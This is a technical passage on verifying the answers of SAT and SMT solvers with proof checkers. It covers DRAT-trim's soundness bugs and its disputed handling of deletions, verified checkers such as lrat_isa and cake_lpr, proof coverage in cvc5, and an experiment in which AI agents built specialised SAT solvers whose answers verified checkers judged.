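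Some evidence suggests that the faults did not affect competition results. The proofs that exploited the missing check were built for that purpose, not produced by a solver. Lammich later ran his verified checker on proofs for all 238 "unsatisfiable" answers that two solvers, CryptoMiniSat and Riss6, had given in the main track of the 2016 SAT Competition. It accepted every proof, so those answers were correct regardless of DRAT-trim's faults at the time. This does not cover the other entrants. But for an honest team's wrong answer to be accepted, the solver's log would also have had to hit the gap in the checker by chance, and both together are much less likely than either alone.

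### The format as defined and as implemented

A second problem affected far more proofs but did not compromise soundness. DRAT-trim and other leading checkers departed from the definition of DRAT by ignoring lines in the log that delete unit clauses. A unit clause here is one with exactly one true literal and all others false once unit propagation on the current formula is complete.

The developers made the checkers skip deletions of clauses that had forced a literal because these deletions interfere with a method the checkers use to save time. A checker lists the literals that unit propagation has forced, in order. A new clause can only add literals at the end of this list, so when the checker works backward through the proof, it can restore any earlier state by removing literals from the end. If the proof deletes a clause that had forced a literal, this method may no longer restore the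 earlier state. Rebola-Pardo and Cruz-Filipe's *Complete and Efficient DRAT Proof Checking* gives an example in which the list holds values for the variables x1 to x8, and the proof deletes the clause that had forced the value of x2. The values of x3, x4, x7 and x8 depended on x2, so the checker has to remove them too. Three of them then return because other clauses also force them, but in a new order.

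Skipping a deletion leaves an extra clause in the formula, which can change the outcome in either direction. Rebola-Pardo and Biere show this with a formula made of all eight clauses that contain x, y and z, each either plain or negated. Every assignment violates one of the eight, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The following proof uses a new variable, w:

| Line of the proof | Following the definition | Ignoring the deletion |
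|---|---|---|
| Add "x or y" | Valid | Valid |
| Add "x" | Valid | Valid |
| Delete "x" | "x" is gone | "x" stays |
| Add "w or not y" | Valid by RAT, since w is new | Valid |
| Add "not w or not y" | Invalid | Valid |
| Add "w" | Not reached | Valid |
| Add the empty clause | Not reached | Valid |

At the fifth line, the checker assumes that w and y are true. If "x" is still in the formula, x is true as well, and the clause "not x or not y or z" forces z to be true. This contradicts "not x or not y or not z", so the line passes. Without "x", the relevant clauses all have two unassigned literals, so propagation never starts. DRAT-trim therefore accepts a proof that is incorrect by the definition.

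The opposite error, rejecting a correct proof, can occur when a proof uses a variable, discards it and uses it again. Suppose the formula contains "x", and the proof adds "w or not x", deletes it, and then adds "not w or not x". Each addition is valid by RAT because no other clause contains w at that point. But because x is true, "w or not x" is a unit clause that forces w, so the checker ignores its deletion. The clause is still present when the checker reaches "not w or not x", and because it contains w, the RAT test fails. Rebola-Pardo and Biere extend these lines to a complete and correct proof that both DRAT-trim and gratgen, a checker by Lammich, reject.

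### Why the verdict "unsatisfiable" was still true

Rebola-Pardo and Biere use a very short theorem to explain why a checker can accept incorrect proofs without wrongly declaring a formula unsatisfiable. Suppose a program changes a proof in any way and then checks the changed version. If the changed version is a correct proof that a formula is unsatisfiable, then the formula is unsatisfiable, whether or not the original proof was correct.

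Ignoring a deletion is the same as removing that line from the proof and checking the rest. In the table above, the remaining six lines form a valid proof. The clause "x" passed its test when the proof added it, so the checker can keep using it. More generally, the guarantee behind RUP and RAT steps holds for the formula in the checker's memory, including any clauses it should have deleted, so reaching the empty clause still proves the original formula unsatisfiable.

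The same argument covers backward checking. A proof with an invalid but unused line passes, because the proof without that line is correct.

The checkers therefore lost completeness, since they could reject correct proofs. Such rejections seem to have been rare in practice. Rebola-Pardo and Biere ran DRAT-trim on the proofs of all solvers in the 2017 SAT Competition. Of 2,085 proofs, it rejected 8, did not finish on 220 and accepted 1,857. It ignored at least one deletion in 95% of the accepted proofs and more than a thousand in 44%.

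### How solvers and checkers came to share the error

These counts show how often checkers ignored deletions, but not how often this changed the outcome. To find out, Rebola-Pardo and Cruz-Filipe built rupee, the first checker that followed the definition. It repairs the list of forced literals after each deletion. When they ran it on 44 proofs from four solvers, it rejected more than half, all of which DRAT-trim had accepted. None of the rejected proofs contained a RAT step, and none came from the solver CaDiCaL. This pointed to a common fault in how the other three solvers wrote their logs.

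Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo (2020), in *Frying the Egg, Roasting the Chicken*, traced the fault to the patch that first added proof logging to MiniSat. MiniSat regularly removes clauses that are already satisfied, to save memory. If the formula contains "x" and "x or y", it removes both but remembers that x is true. The patch wrote a deletion line for each removed clause, including "x", although the solver went on reasoning as if "x" were still there. A checker had to ignore the deletion of "x" to keep the information that the solver still had, so the checker's error canceled the solver's. They could not determine whether the solvers or the checkers had departed from the definition first.

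In the 2018 competition, 30 of 36 solvers were based on MiniSat. The small patch that had made proof logging easy to adopt had therefore spread its error to most solvers, and the leading checkers did not detect it. Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo wrote a faster checker, rate, which follows the definition, and ran it on 3,605 proofs from that year's solvers. It rejected 2,762 of them, or 77%.

A new program that rejects three quarters of its inputs may itself be faulty, so the checker rate writes a certificate for each rejection. The certificate contains an assignment that makes every literal of the disputed clause false, while every clause of the current formula has either a true literal or at least two unassigned ones. Unit propagation cannot derive a contradiction from such an assignment, so the clause fails the RUP test. Similar assignments show that it fails the RAT test. A separate small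 program confirmed all 2,762 rejections without doing any propagation. This applies the idea of a certifying algorithm to the checker's rejections, which previously had to be taken on trust.

A rejection certificate mainly helps developers, who otherwise cannot easily tell whether a proof failed because the solver is wrong, the checker is wrong, or the two follow different versions of DRAT. Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo also supplied patches that stop MiniSat and the winner of the 2018 competition from writing the false deletions, which makes their proofs correct under both versions. The checker rate was about as fast as the established checkers, so performance is no longer a strong reason to ignore the definition.

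### Elaboration and the final check

DRAT-trim is hard to prove correct because its speed depends on the kind of code that is hardest to verify. To deal with the bugs that threatened soundness, researchers therefore split the checking into two stages. A fast, unverified program first elaborates the proof, rewriting it in a longer and more explicit form. A small verified checker then reads the original formula and the elaborated proof and decides whether to accept the proof.

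Elaboration adds the hints described earlier, so the final checker doesn't have to search by unit propagation, which takes most of a DRAT checker's time and needs its most complicated code. The first format of this kind, GRIT, covered only RUP steps. Two groups then independently extended the idea to all of DRAT. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues created LRAT, using a modified DRAT-trim as the elaborator, and Lammich created GRAT and wrote its elaborator, gratgen, and its verified checker, gratchk.

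An error in the first stage cannot cause a false acceptance, because the final checker checks every step itself. In the three-line proof from the beginning of this reference, the first step adds "not b" with the hints 4 and 5. Suppose a faulty elaborator writes 1 and 5 instead. The checker assumes that b is true and uses clause 1, "not b or c", to make c true. In clause 5, "a or not b", a is still open, so there is no contradiction and the checker rejects the step. If the elaborator instead replaced the whole proof, the checker would accept the replacement only if it was valid for the original formula, and the verdict would then be true.

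A wrong hint in a RUP step makes the step fail, but a RAT step could wrongly succeed if the elaborator's hints left out a clause that contains the negated pivot. An LRAT checker therefore goes through the whole formula at each RAT step to confirm that the hints cover every such clause, which is slow when a proof has many RAT steps. A GRAT proof begins with a table of the literals that will serve as pivots, so the checker can keep lists of the relevant clauses from the start.

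The theorems that researchers prove about these checkers state the same independence formally. For their checker in the proof assistant Coq, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues proved the following:

For every formula c and every input O, if refute(c, O) = true, then c is unsatisfiable.

The theorem assumes nothing about the elaborated proof O, which could come from DRAT-trim, a program full of bugs, or someone trying to deceive the checker.

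In an early experiment, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues collected 225 proofs that DRAT-trim had accepted and elaborated. A verified checker written in ACL2, another proof assistant, accepted 212, rejected 11 as invalid, crashed on one and ran out of memory on another. The Coq checker also rejected 7 of the 11 and did not finish on the other 4. Inspection by hand confirmed that the smallest rejected proofs were invalid. The rejections show that DRAT-trim's output was sometimes wrong and that the second stage caught it. They do not show that any of the solvers' answers was false, since a faulty elaborator can turn a valid proof into an invalid one.

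Because nobody has to trust the elaborator, its author can optimize it aggressively. Lammich made gratgen check different parts of a proof in parallel on several processor cores. On the 2016 competition proofs, excluding three on which other tools failed, GRAT took 44 hours to run both stages on one core. DRAT-trim took 72 hours without a verified check, and the LRAT route took 93 hours. With eight threads, GRAT finished all but one of these proofs in 21 hours.

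Hints also remove the difficulty with deletions. A verified checker such as Lammich's later lrat_isa starts every step with an empty assignment and sets only the literals that the hints indicate. It carries no forced literals over from one step to the next, so deleting a clause cannot invalidate any.

### From a week to a few seconds

Verified checkers were at first too slow to use. In *Efficient, Verified Checking of Propositional Proofs*, Heule, Hunt and colleagues describe a proof that DRAT-trim checked in about 1.5 seconds but an early verified checker took about a week to check, roughly 400,000 times as long. The verified checker stored its data in lists that it had to search from the beginning, could not delete clauses, and had to do its own unit propagation.

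With hints, a new verified checker took under 3 seconds for the same proof. Heule and colleagues reached this speed through a series of versions, whose effect is clearest on a 5.6 GB proof related to Schur Number Five:

| Version | Main change | Time |
|---|---|---|
| lrat-1 | Uses hints and finds clauses through a hash table | 5,342 s |
| lrat-3 | Regularly clears deleted clauses out of the table | 2,355 s |
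| lrat-4 | Stores the truth values in an array | 840 s |
| lrat-5 | Reads a compressed proof in sections | 260 s |

DRAT-trim took 20 minutes to elaborate this proof, so the verified check added less than 25% to that time. Each version of the checker also needed a correctness proof. For lrat-4, Heule and colleagues proved that whenever it accepts a proof, the slower lrat-3 accepts it too. They had already shown that lrat-3 never accepts a false answer, so lrat-4 never does either. The chip designer Centaur Technology was already using the checker in 2017.

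By 2024 the speed penalty for verification had disappeared, at least for proofs without RAT steps. Lammich, in *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking*, compared his checker lrat_isa with five others on proofs that CaDiCaL had written for 151 problems from the 2022 competition:

| Checker | Verified | Proofs accepted | Total time relative to lrat_isa |
|---|---|---|---|
| lrat_isa | Yes | 151 | 1 |
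| Lrat-Trim | No | 151 | 1.16 |
| lrat-check | No | 150 | 3.57 |
| gratchk | Yes | 147 | 9.17 |
| cake_lpr | Yes | 138 | 16.66 |
| ACL2 checker | Yes | 57 | 105 |

The ACL2 figure is incomplete because Lammich stopped that run after 14.5 hours, when the checker had processed 66 proofs. The comparison also somewhat favors lrat_isa and Lrat-Trim, which read the compact binary format, while cake_lpr reads plain text. These differences do not affect the main result, that the verified lrat_isa was slightly faster than Lrat-Trim, a highly optimized unverified checker.

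CaDiCaL writes the hints itself, so no separate elaborator is needed and the checker can run alongside the solver. Run this way, lrat_isa added 6% to the computing time, and the user waited 10% longer than for an answer without a proof. With cake_lpr the wait grew by 43%, and 13 of the 151 proofs failed. Six ran out of memory, one timed out, and six failed because the files did not meet cake_lpr's stricter reading of the input format.

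Lammich needed about 40 hours to find the important optimizations in unverified prototypes and another 200 hours to produce the verified version. The effort was modest, but the program is small and its task is simple. The checker accepts only RUP steps with hints. According to Lammich, this was enough for all the top solvers in recent competitions, with one exception in 2023.

### What a user still has to trust

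The usefulness of a soundness theorem depends on its exact wording. Heule and colleagues illustrate this with an "evil parser". A parser turns the characters of a file into a formula, and this one returns a formula containing only the empty clause, whatever file it receives. That formula is unsatisfiable, so the theorem "if the checker accepts, the formula is unsatisfiable" remains true when the checker accepts it, even though the verdict doesn't depend on what is in the user's file.

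Heule and colleagues solved this by printing the formula that the checker had read and comparing it with the input, a method Heule also used for the Schur proof. In their tests, the comparison took less than 0.02 seconds.

Lammich also verified the parser for lrat_isa. He wrote a formal grammar that specifies which formula a string of characters stands for, and proved that no string stands for two different formulas. His final theorem is that if the checker accepts, the bytes in memory are a correctly written unsatisfiable formula. To his knowledge, lrat_isa was the first such checker with a verified parser.

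The available checkers differ in how far their proofs reach, both toward the input file and toward the machine:

| | gratchk | cake_lpr | lrat_isa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | Small and unverified | Partly verified | Verified against a grammar |
| Proof covers the program down to | The code that Isabelle's generator starts from | Assembly code | LLVM code, which a compiler still has to translate |
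| Translation to trust | Isabelle's code generator and a Standard ML compiler | None for the verified part | The LLVM compiler |
| Other unverified code | Code that reads the proof file | A thin wrapper in C | A small C program that loads the files and prints the verdict |

According to *GRATchk* (Lammich 2023), the correctness proof for gratchk starts from the sequence of integers that represents the formula, so it doesn't cover the parser that produces this sequence. The parser is only about 40 lines of Standard ML, a language that stops with an error when a number overflows, which rules out the kind of misreading found in DRAT-trim. Errors in the code that reads the proof file can't make the checker unsound, because the correctness theorem holds for any proof the checker is given.

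cake_lpr comes with a proof that printing a formula in the standard format and parsing the result gives back the same formula. This is useful, but it covers only files laid out as the printing program would write them. The theorem does not determine how the parser reads a file from another source that uses different spacing or line breaks. However, cake_lpr's proof extends closer to the machine code than those of the other checkers. It is written in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has been proved correct, so a compiler bug cannot undo the guarantee.

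CakePB, the verified checker for VeriPB proofs, also comes from the CakeML project and shares this advantage. Its correctness proof is longer because it must cover arithmetic on inequalities and the two strengthening rules. These extra rules add little to what a user must trust, since the proof assistant checks that every rule is sound. A user still has to trust the definition of what it means for a set of inequalities to have no solution.

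None of the four is best in every respect. A user most worried about misread files has reason to choose lrat_isa, and one worried about compilers has reason to choose cake_lpr. Running both on the same LRAT proof would protect against either weakness, because a false answer would have to pass two programs with different parsers, compilers and proof assistants.

Every verified checker still relies on a trusted base of software and hardware. The proof assistant must be sound, which is harder to ensure when AI provers search for ways to pass its checks without a real proof. Isabelle reduces the risk by allowing only a small core program to create theorems, so a bug elsewhere can make a proof fail but cannot make a false statement pass. The operating system must deliver the right file, and the processor and memory must work correctly while the checker runs. Repeating the check on another machine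 guards against a random hardware fault, but not against a design flaw that both machines share.

People must also read the definitions and agree with them. In lrat_isa, defining the meaning of a formula takes only a few lines and the grammar of the input format about half a page, but these definitions still contain choices. For example, Lammich's grammar ignores the number of clauses given in the header of an input file, so lrat_isa will not detect that a file has lost its last few clauses. This is harmless for the answer "unsatisfiable", because adding the lost clauses back cannot create a solution, but it would matter for the answer "satisfiable", because an assignment that satisfies the remaining clauses might violate a missing one.

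## Adding proofs to large existing solvers

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers add theories such as arithmetic, arrays and text strings to SAT solving. They therefore need many more proof rules than the two in DRAT, and their developers must add proof output to each part of the program. This can take years in a large solver such as cvc5, whose Debian package contains about 384,000 lines of C++. Andrew Reynolds, a cvc5 developer, said at the 2025 seminar described by Bjørner and colleagues that the work on proofs had gone on for five years.

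### A different justification for each theory

Philipp gives an example with three constraints: a equals b, p(a) is true, and p(b) is false. Inside an SMT solver, a SAT solver treats "a = b", "p(a)" and "p(b)" as three unrelated variables, so it finds no contradiction. It passes its assignment to a theory solver for equality, which applies the rule that equal inputs give equal results. The theory solver returns a lemma, a clause that always holds in the theory: "a does not equal b, or p(a) is false, or p(b) is true". Once the SAT solver adds this clause, unit propagation reaches a contradiction.

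The proof needs the SAT solver's steps and also a justification of the lemma, which a RUP checker cannot verify because it has no rules for equality. Barbosa, Reynolds and colleagues, in *Flexible Proof Production in an Industrial-Strength SMT Solver* (2022), describe what cvc5 records for each theory:

| Theory | What the proof records |
|---|---|
| Equality | The chain of equalities behind the conclusion |
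| Linear arithmetic | A multiplier for each inequality, chosen so that the weighted sum is impossible |
| Fixed-length binary numbers | The translation of each operation into formulas about single bits |
| Statements with "for all" | The values that the solver substituted for the variables |
| Nonlinear arithmetic | Simple rules for one method; for another, rules that are not inherently easier to check than the problem is to solve |

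Linear arithmetic is one of the easier cases. Suppose the constraints are 2x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 2. Doubling the second constraint and adding the third gives 2x + y ≥ 4, which contradicts the first. Once the solver has found the multipliers, the checker only has to redo the arithmetic.

At the seminar, Nordström asked why proof logging was so much slower in SMT solvers than in SAT solvers. Barbosa answered that an SMT solver runs 30 procedures, each as hard as SAT solving.

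### Proofs for preprocessing

cvc5 also rewrites the problem before and during the search. If it learns that x = 5, for example, it replaces x with 5 everywhere. The proof must show that the new formulas follow from the original ones, because otherwise it refutes a different problem from the one the user posed.

Substitution can work in several ways. Suppose cvc5 has learned that x = u, y = f(z) and z = g(x), and applies these equations to y. Applying them simultaneously gives f(z), applying them one after another in order gives f(g(x)), and repeating until nothing changes gives f(g(u)). All three results are correct, but a proof of one doesn't justify another, so the proof has to record which method the solver used. Some of cvc5's substitutions have thousands of entries.

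To limit the overhead, cvc5 postpones the details. During the search, it records a single coarse step for turning one formula into another by substitution and rewriting. Once it has a complete proof, the solver itself elaborates the coarse steps in that proof by rerunning the rewriter and recording each small change. For example, cvc5 simplifies f(b) + f(a) < f(a − 0) + f(b) to "false". The detailed version swaps the terms on the left, replaces a − 0 with a, and applies the rule that no number is less than itself.

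### Overhead and disabled techniques

By 2022, cvc5's internal proof system had 155 rules. Barbosa and colleagues tested it on 162,060 unsatisfiable problems from the field's standard collection, SMT-LIB, with limits of 300 seconds and 8 GB of memory per problem. These are the total solving times for the problems that every configuration solved:

| Configuration | Problems without binary numbers (116,321) | Problems with binary numbers (29,192) |
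|---|---|---|
| Default, no proofs | 164,000 s | 45,000 s |
| Techniques incompatible with proofs turned off | 166,000 s | 57,000 s |
| Coarse proofs | 284,000 s | 150,000 s |
| Detailed proofs | 299,000 s | 224,000 s |

Barbosa and colleagues use the second row as their baseline and report that detailed proofs increase solving time by factors of 1.8 and 3.9. A user who switches from the default configuration faces a larger slowdown, a factor of about 5, on problems with binary numbers. These figures exclude checking time and any problem that the proof-producing version failed to solve within the limits. By comparison, CaDiCaL took only 7% longer on the earlier sudoku problem when it wrote a proof with hints.

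The incompatible techniques included symmetry breaking, variable elimination in the SAT solver, and using an external SAT solver for binary numbers. Turning them off made little difference to the first group of problems but slowed the second by about a quarter. Version 1.1.0 of cvc5 could use CaDiCaL as its main SAT solver, but it switched to the older MiniSat when a user asked for a proof.

The new design was still a large improvement over cvc5's predecessor, CVC4, which produced no proofs for strings, quantifiers or preprocessing. When producing proofs, CVC4 also had to turn off the simplification that substitutes learned facts into the problem. Barbosa and colleagues found that, on problems without binary numbers, losing this simplification hurt performance about as much as producing proofs did. CVC4 also needed more than 8 GB of memory to produce a proof for about 30% of the binary-number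 problems it solved, according to *DRAT-based Bit-Vector Proofs in CVC4* (2019).

### Holes in the proofs

When cvc5 could not justify a step, it recorded the conclusion and marked the step as trusted. Such a step is a hole in the proof, so the rest of the proof shows only that the formula is unsatisfiable if the trusted step is correct.

In the 2022 tests, 120,473 of 145,683 proofs (83%) had no holes. The share was 92% for problems with binary numbers and 80% for the others. A proof with a single hole counts as incomplete, even if thousands of its steps are justified. Most of the holes came from preprocessing specific to one theory. For strings, all proofs were complete when the problem did not mention string lengths, and 80% were when it did. In nonlinear arithmetic over the real numbers, every proof that used the harder method in the table had holes. At the 2025 seminar, Erika Ábrahám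 said a solution for this theory still seemed "completely out of reach".

A checker has to report holes clearly because a trusted step can introduce any formula, including "false", as cvc5's *Proof format* explains. The checker Ethos therefore reports "incomplete" if a proof contains a trusted step and "correct" only if every step has a justification. Philipp's certificates for the solver z3 are stricter because a hole always fails its check. Their checker still accepts the proof if the final contradiction does not depend on that step.

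### Safe mode and the Ethos checker

In 2025, cvc5's developers reached full proof coverage for a restricted version of the solver. Version 1.3.0 introduced a "safe mode", which blocks features that are not robust or lack full proof support. An earlier form of this option had already disabled experimental theories, such as finite fields and separation logic, along with some extensions of arithmetic. Reynolds reported that all mainstream features now produce complete proofs, and that these cover the theories industrial users rely on. In the release notes, the developers are slightly more cautious and say they "expect" proofs to be complete for everything safe mode allows.

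The developers reached full coverage partly by adding rules and partly by excluding features. This is a reasonable compromise, because users learn at the start that a feature has no proof support instead of finding a gap in the proof after a long computation. A second setting, "stable mode", also excludes fragile features but does not guarantee complete proofs.

Ethos, the program that checks these proofs, is about 10,000 lines of C++. It is a general-purpose checker that reads its proof rules from a separate file. The rules for cvc5 are about 6,500 lines of a language called Eunoia.

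### How far a large rule set can be trusted

Ethos and its rules together are less than a twentieth of the size of cvc5, so checking a proof shrinks the trusted base. But they are about ten times as long as DRAT-trim, which had soundness bugs. Even if Ethos had no bugs, it could still accept a wrong proof if one of the rules were unsound.

Suppose, for example, that the rule set said (x / y) · y = x without requiring that y differ from 0. In SMT-LIB, x / 0 has some unspecified value, so the constraints x = 1 and y = 0 have a solution. The rule gives (1 / 0) · 0 = 1, but any number times 0 is 0. A checker with this rule would therefore accept a proof that the two constraints contradict each other. Such an omission is hard to find by reading through thousands of lines of definitions. Bjørner and colleagues note that even deciding whether a proof system is consistent is highly nontrivial for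 the systems popular in SMT solving.

The rules are also not fully independent of the solver. The developers designed them to represent cvc5's internal reasoning faithfully, so a misconception about a theory could appear in both the solver and the rules and pass the check, much as solvers and DRAT checkers came to share an error about deletions. The documentation warns that the format treats some operators differently from the SMT-LIB standard. For example, cvc5 mixes integers and real numbers internally. Such differences can create a specification gap, where the statement the checker verified differs from the question the user meant. Version 1.3.2 removed mixed arithmetic from proofs by default and corrected some rule definitions.

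One remedy is to justify every rule in a proof assistant, where a false rule has no proof. *Lean-SMT* (2025) presents a tool that translates cvc5's proofs into the proof assistant Lean and relies only on Lean's small core program for soundness. The tool verified 71% of 21,595 proofs, while Ethos verified 98% of a nearly identical set. Both figures include proofs with holes if all the other steps passed. For now, a user has to choose between Ethos's wider coverage and Lean's smaller trusted base. *Improving the SMT Proof Reconstruction Pipeline in Isabelle/HOL* (2025), by Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues, does similar work for Isabelle, where supporting a new format requires a reconstruction function for every rule.

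AI coding agents may reduce this labor. In Philipp's project, agents extended z3 to write certificates and built two verified checkers for them. Verified checkers accepted z3's answers to all 3,726 queries sent by the program verifier Verus. The agents had built the certificate format for the same 20 programs that produced these queries, so the result does not show how well the format would cover SMT problems in general.

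The agents also worked in seven stages to add proofs to clingo, a logic program solver that uses clasp. At each stage, two verified checkers had to accept every proof from a large test set, and the modified solver had to give the same answers and search statistics as the original. In clingo's default configuration, 3,521 of 3,530 runs ended with an accepted proof, and proof output made solving take about 16% longer.

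### Proof skeletons

Another way to reduce the burden on the solver is to leave theory reasoning out of its log. *Extending DRAT to SMT* (2024) argues that existing SMT formats require such small steps that they slow the solver down and make proofs very large. Its own format, eDRAT, adds theory lemmas to ordinary DRAT steps. This produces a proof skeleton in which the propositional reasoning is complete but the lemmas are not yet justified. A separate program justifies them during checking.

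The delay helps because many lemmas turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose the constraints are "x > 5" and "x < 3 or x < 4", and the solver has produced three lemmas:

- **L1:** x cannot be both above 5 and below 3.
- **L2:** x cannot be both above 5 and below 4.
- **L3:** if x is below 3, it is also below 4.

L2 rules out x < 4, so x < 3 must hold. Either L1 or L3 then gives a contradiction, so the proof needs only two of the three lemmas. A solver that justifies each lemma as it goes would also have justified the one the proof doesn't need.

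At the seminar, Joseph Reeves presented a method that repeatedly uses SAT solving and trimming to remove lemmas from the skeleton before they are justified. One version then divides the remaining lemmas among several processors, and another inserts their proofs to produce a fully detailed proof. Reeves and his collaborators also added proofs for preprocessing, which earlier skeletons had left unchecked. They reported shorter solving times, and fewer lemmas to check than with ordinary trimming.

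Skeletons shift work from the solver to the checker, as clausal proofs did for SAT. The shift is riskier here because justifying a lemma in nonlinear arithmetic may require a second solver as complicated as the first, whereas unit propagation is always fast. The skeleton is an incomplete proof until every remaining lemma has a justification.

### A competition without scores

The lack of a common format also made it hard to give SMT developers the kind of incentive that the SAT competitions created. In 2023, SMT-COMP included a Proof Exhibition Track, in which each team submitted a solver and its own checker. The checker had to output "valid", "invalid" or "holey", or report that there was no proof. Solving and checking together had to finish within 20 minutes. The organizers collected the results and planned for a panel of experts to assess each solver, format and checker, but gave no scores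 because they had not fixed a definition of a valid proof.

Fair scoring would have been hard. If each team defines its own rules, a team can get more proofs accepted by allowing larger steps, which makes its results less trustworthy. The organizers therefore made the checker's soundness a central criterion for the panel.

The rules in *20th International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2025)* (Bobot, Déharbe and colleagues, 2025) list five tracks, none for proofs. In one track, solvers produce unsatisfiable cores, which are subsets of the constraints that cannot all be satisfied together. A core earns no points if no solver can verify it. This check is useful, but it relies on another solver's answer, which may be wrong.

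### Why commercial optimizers do not log proofs

Mixed-integer programming (MIP) solvers find the best solution to linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Many of the leading solvers are closed-source. MIP solvers usually calculate with rounded numbers and accept small violations of the constraints, whereas a proof needs exact arithmetic.

This obstacle is becoming smaller. Ambros Gleixner reported at the seminar that version 10 of the open-source solver SCIP has an exact mode that can log proofs for most of the techniques it uses. He and Alexander Hoen also examined a simplified version of SCIP that used ordinary rounded arithmetic. In the vast majority of cases, all its critical decisions were correct. Errors, when they occurred, typically affected fewer than ten of the final branches of the search, so a slower exact method would have to redo only those.

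Gleixner gave mainly economic reasons why commercial solvers lack proof logging. Customers want the best solution they can get as quickly as possible, and they use the claim of optimality mostly as a signal to stop searching. They are not aware of any problem with wrong answers, so a vendor gains little by spending money on proofs. A log might also reveal how the solver works, which is a trade secret.

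Optimality claims matter more in kidney exchanges and auctions, which Gleixner suggested as starting points. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and a wrong claim could mean that someone misses a transplant. In an auction, a losing bidder may want evidence that the rules were followed. Suppose one bidder offers 6 for lot A, another offers 5 for lot B, and a third offers 10 for both. The best outcome is to accept the first two bids, for a total of 11. To prove this, the auctioneer can assign a price of 6 to lot A and 5 to lot B. The third bidder can check in a few seconds that no bid exceeds the combined price of its lots. Since each lot can be sold only once, no selection of bids can bring in more than 11.

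Nobody can tell from the two prices how the solver found the answer. Larger auctions often have no such prices, and the proof must then go through many cases, from which a competitor could learn how the solver divides up the problem. Gleixner called it a good research question whether a solver can log proofs without giving away every secret. One possible approach is to use zero-knowledge proofs from cryptography. Philipp points to work on using them to show that a formula is unsatisfiable without revealing the proof itself.

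## SAT solvers written by AI agents and checked by proof

Philipp's agents added proof output to solvers that people had written. AI agents can also write the solver itself, and proof checking then lets a user rely on its answers without reading its code. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) tested this in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* by having agents write hundreds of SAT solvers, each for a single kind of problem, and using verified checkers to judge the answers.

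### One solver for each family of formulas

A general-purpose solver must handle formulas from chip design, scheduling and pure mathematics, while a solver for only one kind of problem can exploit the structure that its formulas share. Green and colleagues use the term hyperspecialization for creating such single-purpose solvers. One of their solvers handles formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard. It recovers the board from the clauses and shows that the constraints require more rooks than the rows can hold, using a counting argument similar to the pigeonhole principle.

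The formulas came from the Global Benchmark Database, which collects problems from more than 20 years of SAT competitions. It sorts 31,809 formulas by origin into 189 families of between 2 and 9,842 formulas. Green and colleagues gave the agent 80% of each family's formulas for training and kept the rest for validation. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the coding tool Codex. It had two hours of working time and could submit up to ten versions of its solver, but it saw results only for the training formulas.

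The agent's instructions were to work out how the family encodes its problem and then solve that problem directly, using any algorithm. The solver had to answer "unknown" if a formula did not have the expected structure. It was not allowed to recognize individual training formulas or call an existing solver.

Three agents worked independently on each family, one per proof format, for a total of 567 runs. An average run took an hour and a half and cost $37. The agents invented no new algorithms, but they combined known ones in many ways. About 61% of the selected solvers built solutions or proofs directly from the problem's structure, and only 16% relied on clause learning alone.

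### The proof contract

The three formats were DRAT, VeriPB and DPR, which extends DRAT with steps that carry a witness. Each agent's prompt included a contract that explained how to write a proof and what would count as success. The VeriPB contract had three steps:

1. The solver writes a proof that derives new inequalities from the clauses and ends by giving the number of the contradictory one.
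2. The program veripb elaborates the proof.
3. The verified checker CakePB tests the elaborated proof against the original formula.

For example, if constraint 5 is x1 ≥ 1 and constraint 6 is ¬x1 ≥ 1, the line "pol 5 6 +;" adds them. The result, x1 + ¬x1 ≥ 2, is impossible because the two literals always add up to 1. An "unsatisfiable" answer counts only if both veripb and CakePB accept the proof. If the answer is "satisfiable", the verified checker gratchk tests the assignment.

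The lowest average score won. As in the SAT Competition, a verified answer scored its running time, and any other outcome scored twice the time limit, here 1,200 seconds. A wrong answer therefore scored no better than "unknown", so there was no reward for guessing.

### Speed with and without checking

Green and colleagues compared the specialists with the overall winners of the SAT Competition from 2023 to 2026: SBVA-CaDiCaL, Kissat-sc2024, AE-Kissat-MAB and satsuma-iter+kissat. For each family, they used whichever of the four had done best on the training formulas. This makes the comparison harder for the specialists than one with a single general-purpose solver. They also chose the best of the three specialists on the training formulas. The results on the validation formulas were:

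| | Without checking time | With checking time |
|---|---|---|
| Families where the specialist scored better | 121 of 189 | 121 of 189 |
| Average improvement (geometric mean) | 12 times | 5 times |
| Families with an improvement of at least 100 times | 27% | 14% |

The number of wins is the same in both columns because nine families gained an advantage when checking time was counted and nine others lost one. The largest loss shown was in the purdom-instances family, whose specialist scored 917 times better than the baseline without checking time but about 3.6 times worse with it, because its proofs were quick to write but slow to check. The prompt had asked for proofs that were quick to check, but the score that the agents saw left out checking time, so they had little incentive to produce them.

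Only two families had a specialist that scored more than ten times worse than the baseline. The worst was coloring-clique, where the specialist was about 10,000 times worse. The family has eleven formulas, one of which is a shuffled version with renamed variables and reordered clauses. This formula landed in the validation set by chance, so the agent had never seen a shuffled one. Without it, the specialist was 14 times better than the baseline. The result for a small family can depend on a single formula, so the average over all 189 is more reliable.

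A specialist also has to save more time than it takes to build. In simulations, building one was the best choice for most families once a user had more than 2,000 formulas to solve. For small workloads, running an existing solver was usually better.

### What the checkers caught

Green and colleagues also ran the best specialist solver for each family on formulas from all the other families. Most specialists did not attempt these formulas, but in seven pairings of solver and family, the solver gave answers that the checkers rejected.

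One rejection exposed a bug in the specialist for a family called fpga-routing. The program read long lines in pieces of 64 KiB, and if a minus sign fell at the end of a piece, it dropped the sign and turned a negative literal into a positive one. For example, the clauses "not x1", "not x2" and "x1 or not x2" all hold when both variables are false. If a solver loses the last minus sign, the third clause becomes "x1 or x2", which contradicts the other two. The solver would then write a valid proof for the misread formula, and the checker would reject that proof.

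Ordinary testing could easily miss such a bug, since it appears only when a line is longer than 64 KiB and has a minus sign in exactly the wrong place. It did not show up in the solver's own family. Checking each answer catches the bug whenever it leads to a wrong answer, even if nobody thought to test for it.

The other six rejections were false alarms caused by a bug in the existing program dpr-trim, which mishandled clauses that contain the same literal twice. Because dpr-trim only elaborates proofs, the bug could cause a correct answer to be rejected but not a false one to be accepted.

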